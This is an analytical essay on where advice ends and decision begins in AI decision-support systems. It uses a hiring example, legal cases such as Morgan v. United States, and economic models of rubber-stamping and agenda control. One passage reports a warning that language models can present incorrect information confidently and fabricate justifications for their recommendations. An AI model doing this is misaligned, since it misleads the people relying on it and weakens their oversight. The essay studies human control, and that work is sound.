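# Where advice ends and decision begins in AI decision-support systems

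## What decision-support systems do between the data and the decision

A decision-support system is software that gives a person analyses, predictions, rankings or recommendations for a decision that the person formally makes. Doctors use such systems to check diagnoses, banks to assess loan applications, and armies to compare plans. The nominal decision-maker is the person with the formal power to decide, whether or not that person shapes the outcome.

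*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found no single clean definition of decision-support systems in the literature and instead listed six functions. The systems take in data, generate insights for a particular user, let users build their own displays, give users a shared picture, connect to other systems, and automate some of the steps that carry out a decision. The last function comes after the decision. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study with 16 workers in the United States, uses a broader definition that includes systems that produce decisions outright, such as underwriting software that approves or refuses a loan while a banker passes on the answer. Few people would doubt that the software decides in that case, but it is less clear who decides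 when a person still has to approve the output.

### From decision trees to agents

Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* describes a 1966 experiment in which Michael Scott Morton, then a doctoral student at Harvard, had marketing and production managers plan the output of laundry equipment using a computer, a screen and a light pen. Power finds the first use of the term "decision support system" in a 1971 article by Scott Morton and Anthony Gorry. The working paper behind that article, *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971), adopts three phases of decision-making from Herbert Simon, a theorist of organisations and problem solving. "Intelligence" is the search for conditions that call for a decision, "design" is working out possible courses of action, and "choice" is selecting one.

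A problem is fully structured, in their terms, when someone can write down rules for all three phases. Their example is simple stock control with predictable demand. When stock falls below a set level, a formula gives the quantity to order, and nobody has to use judgement. Where no phase has rules, they thought a computer could only provide access to data and useful ways of displaying it. The interesting cases lay between these extremes, with the machine handling the phases that had rules and a person handling the rest.

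Software that recommends decisions is not new. Steven Alter's 1980 study of 56 systems, as summarised by Power, sorted them into seven types, from "file drawer" systems that fetch records to "suggestion models" that work out a specific decision. The suggestion models, however, needed a fairly structured or well-understood task. Since then, software has become able to handle much more without anyone writing the rules first. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems as intricate decision trees (chains of if-then questions) to which developers gradually added knowledge of the field; developers now train models on large volumes of data instead. The person who wrote a branch of a decision tree could, at least in principle, defend it, but no one wrote the rule by which a trained model ranks one loan applicant above another.

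Today's systems take roughly three forms, which products often combine. Predictive scoring uses past cases to give each new case a number, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default. Language models read and write ordinary text, so they can summarise a file, recommend a course of action in full sentences, and work with the letters and reports that older software mostly left to people. Agents also carry out tasks. Given a request, they plan, open web pages, run code and fill in forms, and they may stop to ask for approval along the way.

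Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs everything. A collaborator shares planning and work with the agent, while a consultant comments on a plan that the agent makes and carries out. An approver needs to step in only when the agent cannot get past an obstacle or needs sign-off for a consequential action. An observer can watch and press an emergency off-switch. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, uses the same five levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea equipment.

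A single scale of automation doesn't show when software does nearly everything at one step of a task and nothing at the next. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead addresses which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. This approach suits decision support better because it can show when a human decides only at the last step.

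### Eight stages, one vacancy

A hiring manager has one post to fill and 200 applicants. A system scores them all, shows the manager the top 10 in ranked order with a written summary of each, and recommends one. The manager clicks "approve". The process from applications to signed offer has eight stages: collecting data, filtering it, generating options, shortlisting, ranking, recommending, approving and acting.

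People decide most of what data to collect well before the vacancy opens. The vendor chose which fields the software reads, the employer chose the application form and perhaps a test, and if the scoring model learned from records of earlier hires, somebody picked those records. The system collects what these choices allow. The manager can still find out more, for instance by phoning a former employer, but in practice will do so only for applicants the system puts forward.

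Then the software discards some of the data. It may drop incomplete forms and applicants without a required licence, and it reduces each CV to fields that the model can use. A two-year career break becomes a gap between dates, and the reason the applicant gave in a cover letter may be lost. Feng and colleagues describe a hypothetical research agent that, at the approver level, asks the user for passwords when it meets login screens but ignores any other article it cannot reach. The user might well have wanted those articles, but the agent is not designed to ask about them. How much control the user has over this filtering varies with the product. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco treat letting users build their own displays and redesign workflows as a defining function of these systems. This gives users real control, but they exercise it in advance and over all cases at once, without knowing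 whom their choices will exclude.

Generating options is the only stage at which the hiring system does almost nothing, because the applicants create the options by applying. Elsewhere, the software generates them. Wood and colleagues describe military systems that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action for a commander, who can still think of others. Anyone checking the result afterwards can find a rejected applicant's application on file, but will find no record of a plan the software never proposed.

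Shortlisting cuts the 200 applicants to the 10 with the highest scores. Those scores depend on what the developer trained the model to predict. A model that estimates resemblance to people the firm hired before can produce a quite different top ten from one that estimates job performance after a year. The cut-off of 10 is either someone's choice or a default setting, and the eleventh applicant may score only a fraction of a point below the tenth. The other 190 applicants, 95% of the field, are excluded without anyone having looked at them. The manager can still review them if the product gives access to the full list, but needs a reason to open it.

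Ranking leaves much more of the decision to the manager than shortlisting does, at least formally, because all ten candidates are on the screen and the manager may start with the seventh. But a ranking hides the gaps between scores. The top two candidates may have nearly equal scores while the third is far behind, and a manager who sees only positions cannot tell.

The written summaries deserve more suspicion than the ranking because they look like neutral help with reading. When a language model condenses six pages into a paragraph, it determines which facts the manager sees, and a manager who reads only the paragraph can weigh those facts carefully and still misjudge the candidate. In its guidance on military decision support, CSET warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users more likely to accept erroneous recommendations.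 The manager can check the summary against the original file, but doing so takes much of the time the summary was meant to save.

The system recommends one person, and the user can still choose any of the other nine, but how free that choice is in practice depends on the workplace. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that the AI recommendation "becomes the starting point" at his firm and that anyone who disagrees has to explain themselves to the team. Picking another option, he said, "feels like the decision that needs defending". He was one of 16 people in the study, so his account cannot show how common the pattern is. It does show how the same kind of software can play two different roles, which inspecting the code would not distinguish. Lee and colleagues class a recommending system as an assistant where professionals are expected to evaluate and override its output, as the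 doctors in their sample were. They class it as a manager where the organisation expects staff to follow the output and justify any departure.

Approval belongs to the person by definition, since nothing happens until the manager clicks, and the manager can refuse. But the log entry is the same whether the manager reads ten full files and phones three referees before agreeing with the system or clicks after two seconds. Feng and colleagues distinguish an approver-level agent, which picks a format for a report and asks the user to confirm it, from a consultant-level agent, which may ask the user what the report should achieve. In filling the vacancy, a consultant-level system would ask the manager what the post most needs before scoring anyone. They think the approver arrangement suits tasks with many low-stakes choices, but they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among its unsolved problems.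 They also note that safety tests tend to treat an agent that earns money unaided as more dangerous than one that cannot, although the two carry similar risks if the second can do the same after a simple approval from a user.

In the last stage, the software acts on the decision by sending one offer and 199 refusals and closing the vacancy. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a US Army system already passes orders on to artillery units once a human approves them. They also sketch an extension, not yet built, in which the software would prepare an ammunition order and keep it permanently in draft for a commander to review and send when they choose. At this stage, a person can only stop or reverse the action, and only until its effects become final. A manager can withdraw an offer letter for a day or so with some embarrassment, but many other actions become final immediately.

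The stages are less tidy than the list suggests. In a passage that Gorry and Scott Morton quote, Simon wrote that each phase of a decision is itself a complex decision-making process: "wheels within wheels". Making the shortlist is one such process, with its own search, its own options and a choice concerning 190 people. The manager's click is a later and smaller choice about the rest. Gorry and Scott Morton imagined cases in which person and machine would search for the problem together and the computer would then design and choose the solution. In the hiring system, by contrast, the machine searches and sifts while the human keeps the final choice, which looks like the important part but may leave the least to decide.

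### What depends on the line

Who made a decision matters in practice because many rules apply only where a machine decides. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, covers decisions based solely on automated processing. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

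In the vacancy example, a single button can separate advice from decision. If the employer removes the "approve" button and the top-scoring applicant gets the offer automatically, a machine is hiring and rejecting people. With the button in place, the software produces the same offer and the same 199 refusals, but the employer can say that a person decided, and that approval can take the whole system outside the rule. However, a rule that counted every use of a ranking as a machine decision would be too broad. It would cover a manager who sorts a spreadsheet by exam mark, and hardly any modern office could comply with it.

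The line between advice and decision matters most in a use-based prohibition, a rule that forbids certain uses of AI but not possessing or developing it. "No employer may let software reject an applicant" is such a rule, and so is the pledge that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which the United States and China both affirmed in November 2024. The alternative is to control who can build or obtain the technology, but this is less effective for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run them without the developer's involvement. Once anyone can download a capable model, no authority can recall the copies, and the developer can neither see how people use them nor switch them off. Much of what the law can still regulate is how people use the model, so rules about use have to prevent harms that access controls might otherwise have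 prevented.

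## What makes something a decision rather than advice

A decision is the act that settles which of several open options goes ahead, while advice favours one option and leaves the others open. The act that settles the matter need not be the last or the most official one. If a committee votes five to nil for a candidate and the chair signs the letter the next morning, the vote is the decision and the signature records it. If only one option was ever available, nobody made a decision, even if someone signed for it. A manager who clicks "approve" on a system's candidate has therefore hired that person on paper, but has decided who got the job only if other options were still open and the click settled the choice between them.

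### Three criteria for who decided

Under the formal criterion, the person with the power to sign makes the decision. For the vacancy, that is the manager, as anyone can see from an organisation chart before the first application arrives. The criterion is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it does not account for how carefully the manager considered the choice.

Under the causal criterion, a party made the decision if different input from that party would have changed the outcome. For example, a hiring system recommends Applicant 14, and she gets the offer. If Applicant 31 would have got the offer had only the system's recommendation been different, the system's input made the difference. If 14 would still have got the offer had only the manager's private preference switched to 31, the manager's opinion made no difference. More than one party can meet the criterion. When an offer goes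 out only if the manager and the system agree, changing either one's input changes the result. The criterion is also too broad, since a referee who wrote a lukewarm letter may have changed the outcome too. It works best for comparing the system with the person who approves its output.

The reasons-based criterion concerns whose assessment explains the outcome. If 14 got the job because the manager wanted someone who had run a night shift, the manager's assessment explains it. If she got it because she had the highest score, the manager's assessment does not explain it, even if the manager can give good reasons when asked. People easily produce such reasons, even to themselves, so this is the hardest criterion to apply. There may also be no assessment that explains the outcome, because a score learned from earlier hires may not amount to an assessment of 14.

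Different criteria can identify different deciders even when no software is involved. If a regional director phones the manager and orders him to hire a nephew, the manager holds the formal power, but the director's wish changes the outcome and the director's reasons explain it. In a less obvious case, the manager reads all ten files, prefers candidate 14 for good reasons, and finds that the system also recommends 14, but he would have given way if it had recommended 31. His assessment explains the offer, but under the causal criterion the system is the decider. An observer could not tell him from a manager who would have chosen 14 regardless.

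Deference means adopting the system's output because the system gave it, rather than because one's own assessment agrees with it.

### Advice that people have to follow

The wording of a message is a poor guide to whether it is advice. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes complained that people confuse counsel with command because both come in the imperative. "Do this" can be either, so the hearer has to consider who is speaking, to whom, and on what occasion. Someone giving a command offers no reason beyond their own will, while someone giving counsel argues from the benefit to the hearer. Hobbes thought nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the hearer. But if the hearer has covenanted to follow it, he wrote, the counsel is "turned into the nature of a command."

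An employer who tells recruiters to follow the ranking unless they can justify a departure in writing comes close to making that covenant on their behalf. The policy turns the ranking into an instruction without changing the text on the screen. Under Hobbes's definition, a recruiter who follows the ranking is then obeying the employer, because software has no will of its own to obey.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished decisions from advice by their effect on the hearer's own reasons. His example is two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator's ruling is supposed to rest on the reasons that applied to the two of them, and it then replaces those reasons, so the loser cannot weigh the ruling against the original arguments and conclude that the arguments win. Advice is one more reason to weigh among the rest. By this test, a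 manager who reads "recommended: 14" is taking advice if they ask how much that should count against a weak reference, and is treating the output as a ruling if they stop thinking about the reference.

Raz also argued that when an adviser is right more often than you are over some range of cases, you do best to let the adviser's judgement replace yours altogether. If you instead make up your own mind first and then give the adviser's answer some extra weight, you do as well as the adviser only in the cases where that weight changes your mind. In the rest, you go on making mistakes at your old, higher rate.

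Raz's argument for following rulings is roughly the argument for following an accurate model, and it conflicts with the claim that the model only advises. An employer who tells staff to adopt the output because it beats their own judgement is asking them to treat it as a ruling. But Raz's argument assumes that the person has no relevant information that the adviser lacks, and a manager who has just phoned an applicant's former employer may have some. That gives managers a reason to override the system (to choose something other than what it recommends), but only when they have found out something themselves.

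### Why a sensible superior approves without looking

Even a perfectly rational superior can defer in this way, so such deference need not be laziness. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) model this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and show how one party can hold the first while another holds the second.

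A superior can choose one of at least three projects, or none. A subordinate investigates the projects for her. At the start they all look alike, and at least one is bad enough that choosing blind would be worse than doing nothing, which pays zero. Her best project would earn her an amount B. The subordinate has a favourite of his own, perhaps because it helps his career, and if his favourite goes ahead she can expect α·B. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his interests fit hers. With probability e he finds out what every project is worth, and with probability E she does. Finding out costs her effort, g(E), which rises ever more steeply as E does. Throughout, she can overrule him. Her expected gain is

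E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The first term covers the cases in which the superior knows the projects and chooses her favourite. The second covers those in which only the subordinate knows them. He proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because α·B is better than the zero she gets by refusing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is her best option. The subordinate has real authority here but no formal authority.

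In an invented example, the person who approves projects knows the options 20% of the time, and her adviser knows them 90% of the time. Her own choice goes ahead in 20% of cases and his in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, neither knows the options and nothing goes ahead. She approves every project that goes ahead, but nearly four in five are his choice.

The manager can always look harder, but in the model she raises her effort E only until the gain from a little more, (1 − α·e)·B, no longer outweighs the added burden. Here e is the probability that her subordinate knows the answer, and α measures how well their interests fit. With B at 100, e at 0.9 and α at 0.6, the gain is 46. If e rises to 0.99 and α to 0.95, it drops to about 6. A better adviser gives her less reason to check, and a perfect one gives her none. This suggests that managers will become less vigilant as decision-support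 systems improve, unless there is some reason the model doesn't apply to them.

Part of Aghion and Tirole's theory does not apply to software. In their model, a subordinate who expects his superior to interfere puts in less effort, so the superior may gain by being less involved. Software doesn't put in less effort when users overrule it, so closer checking takes managers' time but doesn't reduce the system's initiative. Other parts apply easily. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority, and they mention external examiners who get involved only once a thesis is finished, when they can usually do little except accept it.

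A footnote in the paper shows that formal authority is still of some use to a superior who can't rank the projects. Suppose one of them would lose her money, but she can't tell which. She can refuse to approve any project until the subordinate produces evidence that it isn't the losing one. This works only if the evidence is "hard", meaning that she can verify it without effort or expense. A language model's fluent explanation of its recommendation is not hard evidence unless the manager can quickly trace its claims to documents.

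### When people always adopt the output

People who worry about rubber-stamping often claim that a system whose output people always adopt has in effect made the decision. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A decision is the act that settles which of several open options goes ahead.
2. The person who approves adopts the system's output every time, and would have adopted a different output just as readily.
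3. So once the output exists, the approval can go only one way, and the outcome is settled.
4. Whatever settled the outcome made the decision.
5. Therefore the system made the decision.

The argument depends mostly on the second half of step 2. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human's choice matches the recommendation, could be 100% because the reviewer is careful and the system is good, just as two competent people marking the same arithmetic test will give the same marks. The argument requires the stronger claim that the reviewer would have followed a wrong output too, and a record of past agreement can't establish that. How often people override systems is an empirical question with its own literature.

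Step 3 holds even though the manager could have refused. Nearly everyone who signs anything could refuse, and objecting on that basis only repeats the formal criterion. If the manager never would refuse, the ability to do so doesn't make the outcome any less predictable once the recommendation appears.

Step 4 claims too much, though. A thermostat settles when the heating comes on, but nobody says it makes a decision. And a manager who resolves in January to follow the system all year could be said to have decided all the year's cases then, without having seen them. Steps 1 to 3 support only the narrower conclusion that the person who approved did not decide this case. They don't establish whether the system decided it, or the employer who required people to follow the system, or nobody. The narrower conclusion is enough for many purposes. If a rule requires a human to decide each case, for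 example, an approval that settled nothing does not meet it, whatever else settled the case.

Four familiar arrangements show how the criteria and the argument behave.

| Arrangement | Who holds the formal power | Whose input changes the outcome | Whose assessment explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant and calculator | Accountant | Accountant, apart from the sums | Accountant |
| Patient and trusted doctor | Patient | Mostly the doctor | Doctor on the treatment, patient on whether it is worth having |
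| Minister and officials' draft | Minister | Officials on detail, minister on policy | Depends on what the minister read and directed |
| Clerk who stamps complete forms | The clerk holds the stamp but may not refuse | Whoever wrote the requirements | Whoever wrote the requirements |

An accountant adopts every result a calculator gives, and would adopt most wrong ones, but the calculator decides nothing because a sum has one right answer and leaves no options to choose between. Hobbes allowed for such cases, and thought that where there are "infallible rules", as in geometry, no amount of experience could match the counsel of someone who knew the rule. But if a bank refuses every loan whose repayments exceed 40% of the applicant's income, a division does settle the application, and the people who wrote 40% into the policy decided it, along with everyone else's. A trained scoring model resembles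 the loan rule, except that nobody wrote the number it applies.

The patient has followed her doctor's recommendations for 20 years, but she would not let him amputate her leg for a cough. Aghion and Tirole quote a definition of authority by Simon in which a worker accepts the boss's choices only within an "area of acceptance". The patient's area is wide but limited, and step 2 is false outside it. She also decides for herself whether the side effects are worth putting up with, and the doctor can't settle that without asking her. A user of decision-support software would likewise need some outputs that they would refuse and some part of the choice that stays theirs.

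The argument is right about the clerk, and hardly anyone would dispute it. He must stamp any complete form, so he decides nothing. The manager who clicks to approve after two seconds, unlike the clerk, has the right to refuse. But if the manager would never use that right, this difference has no effect on who gets hired.

A minister who signs a text after reading one page is a difficult case. Officials who know what the minister wants will draft accordingly and leave out what the minister would reject. The approval could go only one way, but partly because of directions the minister gave months earlier, so the minister's aims help explain the text.

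### Ministers have always had staff

That case raises the strongest objection to the whole argument. People in charge have always worked from other people's drafts. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a small number of the decisions made by the executive branch. If signing a draft meant not deciding, then hardly any head of government, or any judge with law clerks, would have decided much, and the word "decide" would no longer be useful. By this reasoning, software that drafts and recommends would be no different from human staff who do the same.

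The objection is right that reliance alone does not transfer a decision to the adviser. But when courts faced this problem with human advisers, they did not accept that a signature is always enough. A dispute over what agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock went to the U.S. Supreme Court four times between 1936 and 1941. A statute let the Secretary of Agriculture fix maximum rates after a "full hearing". The agencies alleged that the Secretary had signed the rate order without hearing or reading any of the evidence, and that he knew the case only from talking to his employees.

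In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agencies challenging the Secretary of Agriculture's order were entitled to prove that he had made it without considering the evidence and, if they could, to have it set aside. The opinion contains the rule that later courts quote: "The one who decides must hear." The order recited "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court refused to treat that as conclusive, since officials could then satisfy the statute by asserting that they had considered the evidence. The Court also held that if the law allowed the Secretary to hand the task to an assistant, the assistant would have to make the order as well as hear the case.

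In *Morgan v. United States* (1937), the trial judges of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri interpreted "hear" loosely, finding that the Secretary had heard the argument "not with his ears but by reading". The appeal judges called his testimony full and candid, and it described what many senior officials must do. The record had some 10,000 pages of transcript and over 1,000 pages of statistical exhibits. He dipped into it to get its drift, took the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument home to read, and discussed the draft with officials. Then he signed 180 findings that the department's Bureau of Animal Industry had written, changing a few rates. He described the order as "my own independent reactions to the findings of the men in the Bureau".

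In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Secretary of Agriculture's order mainly because the officials who had argued the government's side also wrote the findings, and the market agencies subject to the order saw them only when it arrived. The judges assumed that the Secretary had understood the evidence well enough and declined to probe his thinking. Yet when they refused the government's request for a rehearing, they added that he had not made the findings upon his own consideration of the evidence. The two statements do not fit together very well. In the main opinion, the judges required that the people affected by an order be able to see the draft findings and answer them. In refusing the rehearing, they also criticized the way the Secretary adopted the findings.

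After a new order, the agencies' lawyers questioned the Secretary at length in court about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way. They reasoned that nobody may question a judge like that, and that an official who acts like a judge deserves the same respect. So the person who decides has to consider the evidence, but the losing side generally can't cross-examine him to find out whether he did. The law instead presumes that Cabinet officers are people "of conscience and intellectual discipline".

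Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. Such a person can face a director's liabilities without holding the title, for example for letting an insolvent company keep trading. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell*, reported in 2001, the Court of Appeal held that advice can count as a direction, and that a person can be a shadow director even if the board has not entirely surrendered its judgement. However, nobody becomes a shadow director merely because the board acts on advice they give in a professional capacity. Without this exception, a solicitor whose advice the board regularly followed could become a shadow director. The exception does not protect a solicitor who starts running the company.

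Some of this applies to machines with little change. Officials may let others sift the evidence, so a manager may let software do it, provided the manager still appraises the result. A standard line in the file saying that a human reviewed the case proves as little as the Secretary's recital did. The shadow-director test shows why a pattern over many cases is better evidence of who decides than any single approval. The 1938 ruling suggests showing the affected person the recommendation and its grounds before the approval and letting them answer, a protection that does not depend on knowing what the approver was thinking.

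The exception for professional advice does not carry over to software. Its natural justification is that a solicitor owes duties to the client, answers for bad advice and can lose the right to practise, none of which is true of software. A company that sells the software might accept similar duties, but the exception would then rest on those duties and on what the company actually undertook to do. Software also cannot be a shadow director, because the definition covers only persons. When directors habitually follow a program, the shadow director rule therefore applies only if some person or company is using the program to direct them.

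Staff can also defend their reasons under questioning and offer dissent, which a single system normally cannot. Hobbes advised rulers to hear their counsellors one at a time, so that they could interrupt and test the reasons. In the stockyards case, one official read the proposed order and sent the Secretary a memorandum urging points in the agencies' favour. The Secretary disregarded it, but he had a dissenting view available. A hiring system that ranks 200 applicants with one model usually offers no second opinion unless its designers build one in. Software can have an advantage over staff, though. Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor was that his interests should not conflict with those of the person he counsels, and he thought advisers to the state often failed it. Software has no career to protect, but its developer chose what it should predict, and if that differs from what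 the employer needs, then α is below 1 for the software too.

The 1941 presumption carries over too easily to findings drafted by software. It protects the official who signs, whatever the source of the draft, so it could also protect an official who approves a program's findings unread. Software may help the losing side, though, because it can log how long a reviewer spent on a case and which files the reviewer opened. A court could then learn something about the review without questioning anyone. Judges might still treat the use of those logs as probing the official's mind, and the 1941 opinion doesn't settle the question because it dealt with live testimony.

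### A process without a deciding moment

All the criteria so far assume that there is a single decision to attribute. On another view, there often isn't one. *AI Enabled Decisions*, an essay in E-International Relations, argues that decisions in a modern military are outputs of a process, and that looking only at the moment of command misses most of what shapes them. It compares this process to a recipe, in which replacing nutmeg with chilli powder changes the dinner. Humans may therefore have given up much of their control earlier in the process, before anyone asks whether a human was in control.

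The essay's best evidence is a planning device called the decision point. US Army doctrine defines it as a point in space and time at which the commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a specific course of action. Planners usually list the possible courses of action beforehand in a table that ties each one to events on the ground, and staff compare events with the table during the operation. By the time the commander chooses, others have anticipated the moment, listed the options and interpreted events. If software does the interpreting, it influences when the commander chooses as well as what.

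In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that the law of armed conflict is built around a rational, unbiased person in control of a tool, when in fact tools and users shape each other. She would treat human control as something exercised throughout a system's life, from the choice to invest in it to the evaluation after use. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which she cites, already has some of this breadth. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so planners have duties whether or not they made the final choice.

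The process view is right that the last approval gets too much attention. But taken strictly, it implies that control is spread across investors, developers, planners and users. Each can then blame the others, and a rule that a human must decide has no identifiable decision to apply to. The *E-International Relations* essay ends with the question of exactly where in such a process responsibility can be identified.

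Some steps in a process still rule out outcomes that can't be recovered without going back, such as setting the cut-off at 10 or sending a letter. The definition of a decision therefore still holds despite the objection, if we apply it to each step instead of looking for one person who decided the whole. The criteria can then give different answers at different steps. In the vacancy, the manager may well have decided between Applicants 14 and 31 without deciding anything about the 190 people below the cut-off.

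## Choosing which options the human sees

The 190 applicants below the cut-off were eliminated by option pre-selection, which means reducing the options to a smaller set before the human sees them. Colorado law describes software with this effect as software that "constrains an option set". Software can do this in three ways. It can exclude an existing option, as when the eleventh applicant is left off the list. It can show an option but leave out information about it, for example by listing the seventh applicant without the certificate she attached as a scanned image. Or it can fail to generate an option. A manager who asks a language model how to cover the night shift may get three plans for hiring someone and none for retraining a current employee.

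The retraining plan is the hardest of these to recover because no file contains it. The manager has to think of it, which is probably harder with three plausible plans already on the screen, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen those plans.

### How much the shortlist settles

Information theory offers a rough way to compare the software's cut with the manager's choice. A choice between two equally likely options takes one bit, and a choice among N takes log₂ N bits. If all 200 applicants start with equal odds, picking one takes log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. Cutting 200 to 10 accounts for log₂ (200/10) = 4.32 of those bits, and choosing among the ten accounts for the other log₂ 10 = 3.32. The cut therefore removes 95% of the applicants and accounts for about 57% of the bits.

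| Length of shortlist | Bits the cut settles | Bits left to the manager, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.00 | 5.64 |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 6.06 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 7.64 | 0 |

The last column is an upper limit on the manager's contribution. The manager contributes the full 3.32 bits only if someone who knew the system's output could do no better than chance at guessing which of the ten would get the job. If the manager always picks the top name, the manager contributes nothing and the software determines all 7.64 bits.

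Real applicants do not start with equal odds, though, and the figures are sensitive to this. If a sensible reader would already have given those ten people a 90% chance of including the eventual winner, the cut settles only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, because it mostly removed people who were unlikely to get the job. The calculation also ignores what is at stake. Choosing among ten equally good applicants takes 3.32 bits, and so does choosing among nine good ones and a fraud. It ignores the quality of the judgment too, so a cut by lottery settles as many bits as a cut by an excellent judge of character.

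### The power to write the menu

Bits measure how much the set of options shrank, but not which way this pushes the outcome. A short menu can pull the outcome towards what its writer wants, even when the person choosing from it is well informed and free to refuse. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that puts a single spending proposal to the voters. The voters can accept it or fall back on the status quo. The body wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters prefer.

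For example, suppose the status quo is spending of 0, a single decider would ideally spend 40, and the proposer would ideally spend 100. The decider dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending by the same amount. She would be indifferent between the status quo and an offer of 80, because each is 40 away from her ideal. An offer of 79 is slightly better for her than the status quo, so she freely accepts it. The outcome is 21 below the proposer's ideal and 39 above hers. If she had written the proposal herself, she would have chosen 40.

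In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior approves her subordinate's favourite project because she doesn't know what the projects are worth. The decider here knows everything and still ends up near the proposer's ideal, so studying the offer more carefully would not help her. Her assessment explains why she chose 79 over 0, but not why she was offered 79.

The highest offer she accepts depends on the status quo. With a status quo of 20 it is just under 60, and with a status quo of 30 it is just under 50. At 40 she has what she wants and refuses any increase. Romer and Rosenthal prove that, in majority votes, lowering a status quo that is below the median voter's ideal never reduces the spending the proposer can get through and may increase it. Their example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a new one the department can get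 past the voters, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size of the new bridge doesn't depend on the old one. This means most voters may do better if the body can levy some tax without asking them, because it can then no longer threaten them with zero spending.

The hiring manager can reject all ten applicants and reopen the search. But if the post has been vacant for three months and exhausted colleagues are covering the shifts, the manager will accept somebody quite far from what the job needs. An employer can therefore reduce the shortlist's influence by making it easier to reject everyone on it, for example with a button that brings up the next ten names.

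The analogy is imperfect because a scoring model doesn't calculate how much the manager will put up with, but its list is still skewed if the model predicts something other than what the employer needs. A list of ten is better than a single offer, though by less than it seems. If the decider in the example could pick from 45, 70 and 100, she would take 45 and lose almost nothing. If she had to pick from ten amounts between 75 and 79, she would be hardly better off than with a single offer. Ten applicants who all resemble the firm's previous hires give the manager a similarly narrow choice.

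### When narrowing helps

People sometimes do better with fewer options, even when they cannot overrule the restriction. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people each play ten rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. The map is a 10-by-10 grid of forest tiles. At each step, burning tiles may set fire to their neighbours, and the player picks one burning tile to put out. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ends.

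The system restricts which burning tiles a player may pick. A neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games gives each tile a value, and the system rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. The best tile always stays available. Any other tile stays available if its value, plus a small random boost, comes within a margin ε of the best. For example, if the values are 1, 0.95, 0.88 and 0, and ε is 0.1, the player can pick either of the first two tiles and occasionally the third. At ε = 1 every burning tile is available, and at ε = 0 practically only the best one is. Excluded tiles stay on the screen in faded colours but can't be selected.

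ε sets how much freedom the human has, and the researchers tuned it by experiment. Because of the random boost, small changes in ε change the average result only slightly, so the researchers can learn about nearby values by testing one. Their algorithm tests the midpoint of each interval of ε, drops the intervals that do clearly worse, splits each remaining interval in half and repeats. The best values were around 0.1.

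At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than players without help, on a measure that counts each tile catching fire as a loss. They also did 2.31% better than the network playing alone, a small but statistically significant difference. Most of the improvement came from the machine, since the network alone beat unaided players by a wide margin. The players' gain over the network probably didn't come from extra information, because the network worked from the state of the same map.

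A player at ε = 0.1 can choose only among tiles that the network rates as nearly equal, even if the player is certain that the network is wrong about the fire. The tuning also requires a score that arrives quickly. Each game ended with a count of surviving trees, whereas an employer would have to wait perhaps a year to see how a hire turned out. The researchers also acknowledge that they studied a single toy task.

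The method grew out of work on classification, in which an expert must choose a label from a short list that a model supplies. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) describes the basic trade-off. A shorter list makes the expert's task easier but is more likely to omit the right answer.

When a system's list of options leaves out the right answer, it harms people who would have found that answer themselves. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm: a person who would have been right alone is wrong with the system. Average accuracy can rise even when this happens. If a person gets 77 of 100 cases right unaided and 85 with the system, the system may have corrected 12 errors and caused 4 new ones. They estimate the harm from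 unaided answers alone, by counting the cases in which the person was right and the model's list would have left out the right answer. The estimate assumes that nobody does worse with a shorter list that still contains the right answer. This is plausible, but no experiment can verify it, because the same person can't see a case for the first time with both lists.

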